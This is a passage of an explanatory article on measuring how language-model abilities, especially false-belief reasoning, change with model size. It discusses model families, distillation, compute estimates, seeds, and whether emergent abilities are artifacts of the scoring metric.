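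The Pythia models still differ in more than size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the 12B one. Depth also changes unevenly, since the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has 16 wider ones. An ability that depends on depth could get worse between those two sizes.

The larger problem is that Pythia models are weak. The table gives some of the suite's own scores, in percent. The prompts included no worked examples, except on the last test, where they included five.

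| Test | What it asks for | Guessing | 70M | 1B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 25 | 60.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 25 | 37.4 | 56.9 | 70.2 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 25 | 18.1 | 24.4 | 31.8 |
| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 50 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 63.9 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 25 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 22.4 |
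| WSC | Who or what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.5 |

All eight Pythia sizes score between 19% and 25% on LogiQA. A test can't measure improvement among models that are all too weak for it, so these scores don't show that logical reasoning is independent of scale. On MMLU, for example, every Pythia model scores at chance, but Llama 3's instruct variants rise from 69% at 8B to 87% at 405B.

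All eight sizes score exactly 36.5% on WSC, well below chance, most likely because they all give the same one of the two possible answers to every question. Without worked examples, and about two-thirds of the way through training, the 12B model scored 63.5%, the score for always giving the other answer. The 6.9B model was still at 36.5% at that point, so a graph would have shown a 27-point jump with size that probably had nothing to do with understanding pronouns.

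*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out all Pythia models below 410M parameters because they performed poorly. This reduces the size ratio between the largest and smallest available models from about 170 to about 30.

### OLMo 2: stronger and still open

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and many checkpoints for OLMo 2, whose models are much stronger than Pythia's. By the 6ND formula, the 13B model used about 18 times the training compute of Pythia 12B. However, OLMo 2 is less well controlled than Pythia. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that the 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens and the 13B model on 5 trillion, so the larger model has 1.9 times the parameters but used 2.3 times the compute. The date codes in the model names also run from November 2024 to April 2025, so the institute may have adjusted its recipe between sizes.

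OLMo 2 has an advantage for studying post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public versions of all four sizes after pretraining, after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after the final stage. Researchers can check whether a social ability already rises with size in the base models or does so only after a particular later stage. They can also use the checkpoints saved during pretraining to track how false-belief scores change.

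Openness no longer requires giving up much performance. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin, an open project, trained a 32B base model that beat OLMo 2 32B on 32 of 42 tasks and ranks alongside Qwen 2.5 32B. The team also disclosed that a cached maths dataset had contaminated its first attempt at the final phase of training, which it then repeated with clean data. Outsiders would have little chance of finding such a problem in a closed dataset.

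### Llama and Qwen: less disclosure

Meta describes Llama 3's training data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) but does not release it. About half of the tokens are general knowledge, a quarter maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. The 8B, 70B and 405B models share a corpus and a standard design, so the base models allow a reasonable comparison across sizes. The instruct models are less comparable, because Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training.

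One of Meta's experiments suggests that a family's slope can be distorted even when all its models share the same training recipe. Meta added the training sets of two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of pretraining. This improved the 8B model's performance by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but made almost no difference to the 405B model. Meta left such data out of this phase for its released models. If a developer included it for every size, small models would gain most and the benefit of size would look smaller than it is. A family intercept can't correct for this because it adjusts every model in the family by the same amount.

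Alibaba discloses less about Qwen. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested Qwen 2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia, and noted that training details were public only for Pythia. They measured how much more uncertain a model is when writing its own text than when predicting human text, an error that grows as the model writes more. On ordinary text, a tenfold increase in model size cut this error by about a quarter in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, but hardly at all in Llama 2 and Pythia. They suspect that changes in the data mixture explain the difference, but they could not test this without controlled data.

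The Qwen3 base models are better documented. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every size was pretrained in the same three stages, on about 36 trillion tokens in total. That is twice as many tokens as Qwen 2.5 was trained on. Even the 0.6B model was trained with about six times the compute of Pythia 12B, so small Qwen3 models may do well on tests that every Pythia model fails.

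Qwen scores depend on a model's version as well as its size. The Qwen team found that Qwen3 base models perform about as well as Qwen2.5 models roughly twice their size, so a graph that mixes the two is a cross-family comparison. A change in post-training alone can even make a smaller model outscore a larger one. In scores from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the original Qwen3 4B gets 58.0% on MMLU Pro and the original 8B gets 63.4%, but the later 2507 version of the 4B model gets 69.6%. On a set of competition maths problems, that version scores 47.4% and the original 8B scores 20.9%. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that larger models perform worse.

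### Distillation as a hidden break

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the word that actually comes next. If a story continues "John looks for the book in the box", the target is "box" and nothing else. In distillation during pretraining, a larger teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 70% for "box" and 20% for "basket", and the student learns to match them. The student minimises this sum over possible next tokens x, where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities given the preceding text:

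−Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x)

Each token therefore carries more information than it would in ordinary training, including some of what the teacher has learned about characters like John.

Google trained Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models by distillation and its 27B model from scratch. The Gemma team's *Gemma 2* (2024) compares the two methods directly. A 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7B teacher. In another comparison, a distilled 400M model predicted text as well as a 1B model trained from scratch.

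A boost like this for only the smaller models would hide several points of the real benefit of size. But Gemma 2's 27B model trained on 6.5 times as much text as the 2B model, which exaggerates the benefit of size. We can't tell from the published scores which effect is larger.

Llama 3.2 has a similar break. According to Meta's information page *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning (removing parts of a larger trained network), then restored their performance by distillation, with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) identifies the pruned network as Llama 3.1. Researchers often add these two models to a Llama 3 sweep as its smallest sizes. The "Llama 3" models in Cao and colleagues' study are 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B, so two of the four points come from models made in a different way. Qwen 2.5 gave similar slopes, so distillation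 is less likely to explain the whole result.

Qwen3's post-training method differs by model size. The 32B model went through four stages of training in reasoning and other skills. Alibaba instead distilled the 14B and smaller models from Qwen3-32B or the 235B flagship. Each smaller model first trained on answers written by the teachers, then wrote its own answers and learned to match a teacher's probabilities for them. Distillation took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage training and gave better results. In a sweep of post-trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, the method therefore changes between 14B and 32B. The base models are not affected by this change.

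### Counting the teacher's compute

The teacher's compute, which 6ND leaves out, can exceed the student's own. Take Gemma 2 9B, for which the team describes its target as distillation from 27B to 9B. The student's own training comes to:

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

If the teacher processed each token once, at two operations per parameter, its predictions cost:

2 × (27 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

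Generating the teacher's predictions would alone double the compute used to train the 9B student. Training the teacher took another 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about five times the student's own total. A graph of score against 6ND leaves out both, so it understates the compute used to produce the 9B model.

Generating the teacher's predictions can take much less compute than training the students. For Llama 3.2, Meta lists 86,000 processor hours for generating them and about 830,000 for training the two students. Running both teachers over all 9 trillion tokens would have taken nearly six times as many operations as training the students, so the teachers probably processed only part of the text. Leaving out the teachers' own training matters much more, because training Llama 3.1 70B took almost 100 times the compute that 6ND gives for Llama 3.2 1B.

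Synthetic data also involve compute that 6ND leaves out. Alibaba used Qwen 2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's pretraining. 6ND therefore underestimates the compute behind every Qwen3 size, but because all sizes are affected, this does not create a break within the family.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would not fix the graph. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that larger teachers do not always produce better students. In one experiment, where every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, a 3.8B teacher produced better benchmark results than an 8B one. Even teachers weaker than their students helped. The safest approach is to treat distilled models as a separate group or leave them out.

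Some evidence also suggests that distillation leaves certain properties unchanged. Vicidomini studied directions in a model's internal activations that separate true statements from false ones, with a different direction for each kind of fact, such as a person's native language. These directions are arranged similarly relative to one another in different models. Vicidomini predicted that shared distillation would explain the similarity, then tested this with two models trained without a teacher, OLMo 2 1B and TinyLlama 1.1B. The prediction failed, because both matched the other models more closely than the distilled Gemma and Llama models did.

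This is somewhat reassuring for studies that use probes, but all 14 models had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the results come from a single dataset of facts. TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 1B also differ in their training data, which could have hidden an effect of distillation. The study did not compare test scores, where Google found a clear effect and Wang and Heckel found a lasting one.

### Tokens per parameter

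Even in a sweep without distillation, the ratio of training tokens to parameters changes along with size. Fifteen trillion tokens amount to about 1,900 per parameter for Llama 3.1 8B, 210 for the 70B and 37 for the 405B. In Pythia, the ratio falls from about 4,300 at 70M to 25 at 12B. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes about 20 as the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed training budget. Meta deliberately trained its smaller models far beyond that point because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run.

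A sweep that trains every model size on the same amount of text can't show what more text would do. In the Sloth equation, a fixed D makes the text term, β₂ log D, part of the family's baseline, and the measured slope is then β₁ + β₃ log D. That slope applies to that amount of text and could differ between 0.3 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. Forecasts based on it have the same weakness, and *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues this in its title.

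### Checkpoints as a second axis

Checkpoints help because they vary the amount of training text while the number of parameters stays fixed. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 of them for each Pythia model. By the 6ND estimate, Pythia 12B has used as much compute after 35 billion tokens, at about step 17,000, as Pythia 1.4B has by the end of training. Comparing these two checkpoints tests whether the same amount of compute improves an ability more when it is used for a larger network or for more text.

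Checkpoints can also reveal changes that a comparison of finished models would miss. Biderman and colleagues examined whether models answer questions better when the relevant terms are common in the training data. In models with 2.8B parameters or more, this link appeared only after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent from smaller models throughout.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unfinished model because developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, which lets the parameters settle. Pythia 1.4B has completed this process, but the 12B model at step 17,000 has barely begun it and would probably have scored higher if its schedule had ended there. Magnusson and colleagues fitted the compute part of their scaling laws only to finished models for this reason. But for ranking training datasets, they found unfinished models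 as useful as finished ones that had used the same compute. The schedule may therefore matter less for comparing models at the same stage of training than for measuring how quickly scores rise with compute.

Checkpoints from one run also share its data order and starting point, so 154 of them are far from 154 independent models.

### Three to eight sizes, each trained once

Training the same model again with a different random seed gives a slightly different score. Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation between runs of up to 2 points for their 1B models. If the standard deviation is 2 points at every size, and scores otherwise rise linearly with the logarithm of size, the standard error of the slope is 2 divided by the square root of the sum of the x values' squared distances from their mean, with x counted in tenfold steps as before.

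| Sweep | Sizes | 95% margin if the noise is known | Typical 95% margin if estimated from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | ±3.2 points | ±21 points |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | 6 | ±2.8 points | ±4.0 points |
| Pythia | 8 | ±1.9 points | ±2.4 points |

The margins are for the gain per tenfold increase in size. With only three sizes and no outside estimate of the noise, a researcher can hardly tell a strong effect from none. Noise between runs is only part of the uncertainty, because the gain often changes with size. Llama 3's MMLU score rises by 14 points from 8B to 70B but by only 4 from 70B to 405B, so no single slope describes it.

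EleutherAI trained each original Pythia model once because 25 seeds per size would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) combines these with the single runs of larger models to compare how models develop during training. But models at the five repeated sizes tend to score near chance on harder tests, so the repeated runs are of little use for estimating noise on a false-belief or planning test.

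### Suites that vary size, data and seed separately

Newer suites address some of these problems. Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide suite has 1,050 models, covering 25 training datasets, 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters, and three seeds. Below 1B, the runs for the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the planned compute. Every full run uses 100 tokens per parameter, so the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, and comparing finished models can't separate their effects. A ranking of datasets based on 150M models correctly predicted about 80% of comparisons at 1B when the researchers averaged ten benchmarks, but Social-IQA was hard to predict at every scale, which is a reason for caution about social tests.

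*Signal and Noise* uses a grid that separates model size from the amount of training text. The grid has five model sizes, from 190M to 3.2B parameters, each trained on five token budgets, from half to ten times the compute-optimal number. The study also includes 20 extra runs at 1B, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders, so researchers can distinguish these two sources of noise.

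Marin's Delphi suite, which its developers say Pythia inspired, reaches larger scales. It contains models of different sizes trained at each of several fixed compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. For example, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* has about one token per parameter. The team used much smaller runs to predict the final loss of its largest model (25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens) to within 0.2%. Marin has also released sets of models at fixed compute budgets for three training datasets, which allows comparisons of data as well as size.

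Among these suites, only DataDecide varies size, data and seed together, and its largest model has 1 billion parameters. Delphi's largest model was trained with about a seventh as much compute as Llama 3.1 8B.

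## Do these abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it seem so?

Most model families have only a few sizes, so a steep rise in scores between two of them can look like the point where an ability begins. The usual definition of this pattern comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which calls an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted it. The first examples came from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, whose arithmetic scores seemed to jump at the largest size. The idea worried safety researchers in particular, because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without any sign of it in tests of its predecessors.

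Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

### From a smooth rise to a jump

The argument starts with a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Within a family, loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. If the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, N, that probability is:

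p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Suppose an answer is L tokens long, like the digits of a sum, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If each token has probability p of being right, independently of the others, the chance of full credit is p^L. The table applies this formula to five imaginary models of increasing size.

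| Each token right | Five-token answer fully right | Ten-token answer fully right | Average wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5 |

The chance of getting a token right rises by 10 points at every step, but the score on ten-token answers stays near zero for three models and then climbs to 35%. On a test with 100 such questions, each of the two smallest models would probably get none right, and a reader might conclude that they lack the ability. The last column is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. It falls by half a token at every step.

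Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51%, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. But the score on a whole test jumps like this only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

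### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size. When the same answers were scored by edit distance, performance improved smoothly. On a larger set of questions, even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

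Four sizes are too few to establish that a curve is smooth, especially since the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. But the extra questions show that the small models scored zero because the original test had too few questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed there appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. One requires the answer to match the target text exactly, and the other gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. The 92% figure may partly reflect how often BIG-Bench uses these metrics. A second check is more convincing because it changed only the metric. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, and the jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score. They add that some jumps probably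 occur by luck, since 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations (they put the number at about a million).

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reported cases. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks improved gradually at classifying single handwritten characters but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to get several right in a row.

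So scoring can produce a jump where the underlying change is smooth. This does not show that scoring produced a given jump in a language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not rule out real emergence.

### Did theory of mind emerge in GPT models?

The best-known claim of this kind about a social ability comes from Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, whose *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested 11 models on 40 new false-belief tasks. Each task has eight short stories, and a model had to get all eight right to solve it. Older models solved no tasks. GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children did in earlier research. Kosinski suggests that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language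 skills.

The study's preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), gives an example. Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model must complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn) and another about what she tells a friend she has found (chocolate). In three control stories, Sam's belief is true because she looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Four more stories repeat these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve one task, a model must complete both sentences correctly in all eight stories, for a total of 16 correct answers.

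The scoring rule is p^L again, with L = 8. If the eight stories were independent and equally hard, the share of stories that a model gets right would be the eighth root of its task score:

0.20^(1/8) ≈ 0.82

0.75^(1/8) ≈ 0.965

An improvement from 82% to 96.5% in accuracy on each story would therefore look like a rise from 20% to 75% in the share of tasks solved. A model could also perform quite well and still score zero. If it got 60% of the stories right, it would have about an even chance of solving none of the 40 tasks.

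The independence assumption hides how the errors are distributed. For example, a model that always names whatever is on the label passes the false-belief story and one control in every task, but fails the other two controls. If a model solves 20% of tasks, the share of stories it answers correctly could range from 20%, if it gets every story wrong in the tasks it fails, to 90%, if it gets only one wrong in each. For a task score of 75%, the range is 75% to 97%. The published scores are therefore compatible with either a small or a very large improvement between the models, and only results for the individual stories could show how large it was.

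Changes to the test also moved the ability's apparent starting point from 2020 to late 2022. An early version of *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that the first GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of the tasks and that the second, from January 2022, solved 70%. Kosinski then revised the stories and added the true-belief controls in response to reviewers' criticisms. In the published study, no model older than davinci-003 solved any task.

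*Making sense of transformer success* nevertheless treats the results as thresholds in size. It concludes that models below 100 billion parameters have no theory of mind, that GPT-3.5, with 175 billion, matches a three-year-old, and that GPT-4, with over a trillion, matches a seven-year-old. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, and the 11 models differ in age and training as well as size. Even if they differed only in size, a strict scoring rule could have made steady progress look like sudden jumps.

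### When a strict rule is the right one

Kosinski was right to score strictly, because a model could pass false-belief stories by assuming that the character is always wrong or by repeating the label. The controls catch both shortcuts, since a model that tracks Sam's beliefs has to change its answer when she looks inside the bag. If researchers averaged over the stories instead, a model that always repeats the label would score 50% without tracking what Sam knows.

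Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, ask for more controls to rule out explanations such as associative learning. More controls would make the test more convincing but lower the scores. With 12 independent stories per task instead of eight, a model that gets 82% of stories right would solve 9% of tasks, and one that gets 96.5% right would solve 65%, so the ability would seem to appear later.

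All-or-nothing scores also matter in practice. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Much reasoning is similar, because one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. According to the post, people also often can't break a hard task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may therefore not reveal which new tasks it will be able to do.

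Strict scoring is therefore a good way to test whether a model is dependable, but researchers also need a graded score for the same answers to see how the ability grew.

### What a change of metric leaves unexplained

Graded scores do not always produce a predictable curve. In a later study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step in calculating multiple-choice scores, using models and checkpoints from five families. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute within a family.

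On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the probability a model assigned to the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing this probability by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but accuracy correlated with compute even less. The other benchmarks, including Social-IQA, showed similar patterns.

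Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because a researcher has to know how scale affects the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the right answer is "box" and the wrong one is "basket". A smaller model gives them probabilities of 2% and 1%, and a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer has become twice as likely, but its share of their combined probability has dropped from 67% to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Trott and colleagues' false-belief test compares two words in this way.

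The format of a question also affects when an ability seems to appear. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model's knowledge of the same facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000. It learned to verify statements later still, in the last stage of pretraining. If other models develop in a similar order, abilities will tend to appear late on true-or-false tests like the one Street and colleagues used.

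On some benchmarks, the jump remains when the metric changes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that results on MMLU and CommonsenseQA still stay flat and then rise under a continuous metric based on probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report that the choice of metric does not fully explain emergence on MMLU. In their experiments, the jump faded gradually as models trained more on the test task, and scores began to rise at much smaller model sizes. Their regression also fitted better after this training, with R² rising from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K. Much of the apparent emergence on these tests may therefore reflect when models learn to handle the task's format.

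### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues used the same effect to forecast jumps. They plotted the scores of the 3B, 7B and 13B OpenLLaMA models against pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, so on these tests size seemed to help only by making a model better at predicting text.

None of the 3B checkpoints did meaningfully better than guessing when given only a few worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on a task, some of them did, and more fine-tuning data moved the starting point to weaker checkpoints. The team described the shift with an equation:

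E = k × (log n)^α + C

E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, n is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. Setting n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

On all four tests, forecasts made using only the 3B model were within 0.1 units of loss of the point where the larger models' scores actually rose. But the method worked only up to about four times the compute in advance on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar. For comparison, the largest Llama 3.1 model used about fifty times the compute of the smallest.

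Snell and colleagues also compared two OpenLLaMA versions that differ only in their training text. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the second version's scores began to rise at a weaker level of general text prediction than the first's. The point where scores jump thus depends on the data, so it is unlikely to mark a minimum size that every model must reach. It remains unclear whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused.

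### One run per size

A model's score depends on chance as well as on its size and data, because training starts from random parameters and takes the text in a random order. All of these studies treat the score as if size and data alone determined it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that for some skills, chance determines whether the scaling curve jumps.

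They first trained small networks from scratch to add numbers, with 200 random seeds at each size. The networks practised on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes the results formed two clusters. Some runs had found a method that works for longer numbers, and the others mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. A researcher who trained only one seed per size could get either a jump or a fairly straight line from the same data and settings.

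Suppose a successful run scores 80 and a failed one 25, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. The average score then rises steadily from 28 to 77. But someone who trains each size once will see a single jump of 55 points about two-thirds of the time, and otherwise will usually see scores go up and down as size increases.

Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so a thresholded metric did not cause the clustering. There were real capacity thresholds, but they occurred at small model sizes. For addition, successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. On a counting task, single-layer networks never handled longer sequences, however wide they were.

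Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team imitated separate runs by replacing the last attention layer and the output layer of the Qwen2.5 base models with random values. They used the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained each whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. The main text describes 80 reinitialisations for each mixture, but an appendix gives 20, apparently for the larger model.

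| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Result for Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the runs near 0% had failed to produce valid answers. At a 10% share, the loss also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth cluster, so the runs did not split into two groups in overall quality.

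With the same 10% share, every run of the 1.5B model scored around 25% or above. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but they also trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, which could account for some of the difference. Putting new top layers on a trained network is also a rough substitute for new pretraining. The split was mainly between runs that had learned the answer format and runs that hadn't, so the experiment is better evidence about multiple-choice tests than about knowledge or reasoning.

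If scores on false-belief or planning tests also form clusters, noise estimates that assume a single cluster will be badly wrong, including the 2-point standard deviation used earlier to work out margins for the Llama, Qwen and Pythia families. A researcher with one run per model size cannot check whether scores cluster.

### The order in which skills appear

Thresholds also affect which skills appear to come first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models from four families, with about 20 checkpoints per model. The models learned to copy text early, followed by tasks such as changing capitalization and forming plurals, and then translation. Multi-step arithmetic was among the later skills.

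How similar this order was across models depended on the definition of "appear". One definition uses an absolute threshold, such as the first checkpoint with 50% or 80% of answers right. The other uses a relative threshold, the first checkpoint at which a model reaches half, or four-fifths, of its own best score.

| Definition | Average rank correlation between models | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
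| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% correct, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Four-fifths of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The researchers think the absolute version is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. This is plausible, but the absolute version is also biased. Tasks that a model never masters all tie for last place, so two models' rankings can match partly because the same tasks are too hard for both. The study also tracked training time within each model and included no false-belief stories, so it doesn't show the order in which social abilities appear as models get larger.

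### Reading a curve of score against size

Suppose the 8B, 70B and 405B Llama 3.1 models score 50%, 53% and 85% on 192 false-belief stories with two possible answers each. Theory of mind would then seem to emerge somewhere above 70 billion parameters.

A sudden rise in scores may come from the metric, so that is the first thing to check. If each story is scored separately, the percentage correct may hide gradual progress that a graph of the probability given to the right word would show. If the score counts only sets in which every story is answered correctly, we should expect it to rise steeply even when the model improves steadily.

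Scores near chance level carry little information. Guessing gives 50% here, with a margin of about 7 points either way, so the 70B model's 53% doesn't show whether it has the ability. The model might prefer whichever place the story mentions last, which could hide the ability, just as the Pythia models probably gave one fixed answer to every pronoun question. If a model got credit only for answering eight stories all correctly, guessing would score 0.4%, and a fairly capable model could score close to zero.

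Llama 3.1 has no model between 70B and 405B, so the score could rise steadily over that range or jump at any point in it. Meta also released only one training run of each size, so nobody can tell whether a second 70B model would have scored 53% or 85%.

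## Do larger models reason better about other people's beliefs?

Larger models usually reason better about other people's beliefs, but the gain depends on the kind of story, and some of it may come from better reading in general. Two teams tested this in 2026 with the same 192 false-belief passages. One found that accuracy rises with model size, while the other found that size helps when a character's belief is false and hurts when it is true. These findings are compatible because a change in a model's preferred answer can lower its score on some stories even while the model gets better at following what the characters know.

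### One test, 41 models

Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They turned a model's probabilities for the two places in each passage into a single score. For John's book, which Mary moves from a box to a basket, it is:

log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

A positive number means that the model favours the box. That is correct if John missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

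A model counted as sensitive to John's knowledge if its log odds shifted reliably with whether he saw the move. After a correction for testing many models at once, 14 of the 41 passed. This standard is lenient because a model that always favours the box can pass by favouring it less strongly when John saw the move. A model is accurate only if its log odds change sign, which happened often in few models. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score was 74.5%, from versions of OLMo 2 13B. The 613 people in the comparison group, who each read one passage, got 82.7% right.

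Trott and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a model's accuracy from the logarithms of its parameter count and training token count, and from whether it had instruction training. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of 2. Neither training tokens nor instruction training had a significant effect. Together the three factors explained 44% of the variation in accuracy between models.

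### Can the regression separate size from family?

The regression has no term for model family, but it includes training tokens, which partly stand in for one because most families have roughly one token count. However, a family's baseline doesn't rise steadily with its token count, as a single slope for tokens assumes. The best OLMo 2 model beat every Qwen 2.5 model after training on about a quarter as much text. If that is because OLMo 2 has a good training recipe, the regression can't properly account for the advantage. Its estimate of the effect of size may include some of it, because OLMo 2's best models are large for this sample.

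The finding about tokens is weaker than it looks. Many of the small models are from Pythia, whose models were all trained on little text, so few tokens, small size and an old recipe tend to occur together. The estimated effect of tokens also depends mainly on differences between five families. If models in the same family have a correlation of 0.8, the formula given earlier implies that 41 models in five families provide about as much information about this effect as six independent models. A high correlation is plausible, because Trott and colleagues found that models' answers cluster strongly by family. With so few independent cases, a large effect of tokens could easily go undetected.

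The effect of instruction training is similarly hard to isolate. The 21 instruct models averaged 59.4%, which means that the 20 base models averaged only about 53%, but Pythia has no instruct variants, so some of that gap must reflect which families have instruct models. Rephrasing the passages as questions, in the format that each instruct model was trained on, raised the instruct average to only 62%, so an unfamiliar format does not explain most of their errors.

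A further test of seven larger models, including Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, also shows how much families differ. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but the best, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 73.4%. At 8 points per tenfold increase in size, a 70B model should score about 6 points higher than a 13B one, but none of the seven beat OLMo 2 13B.

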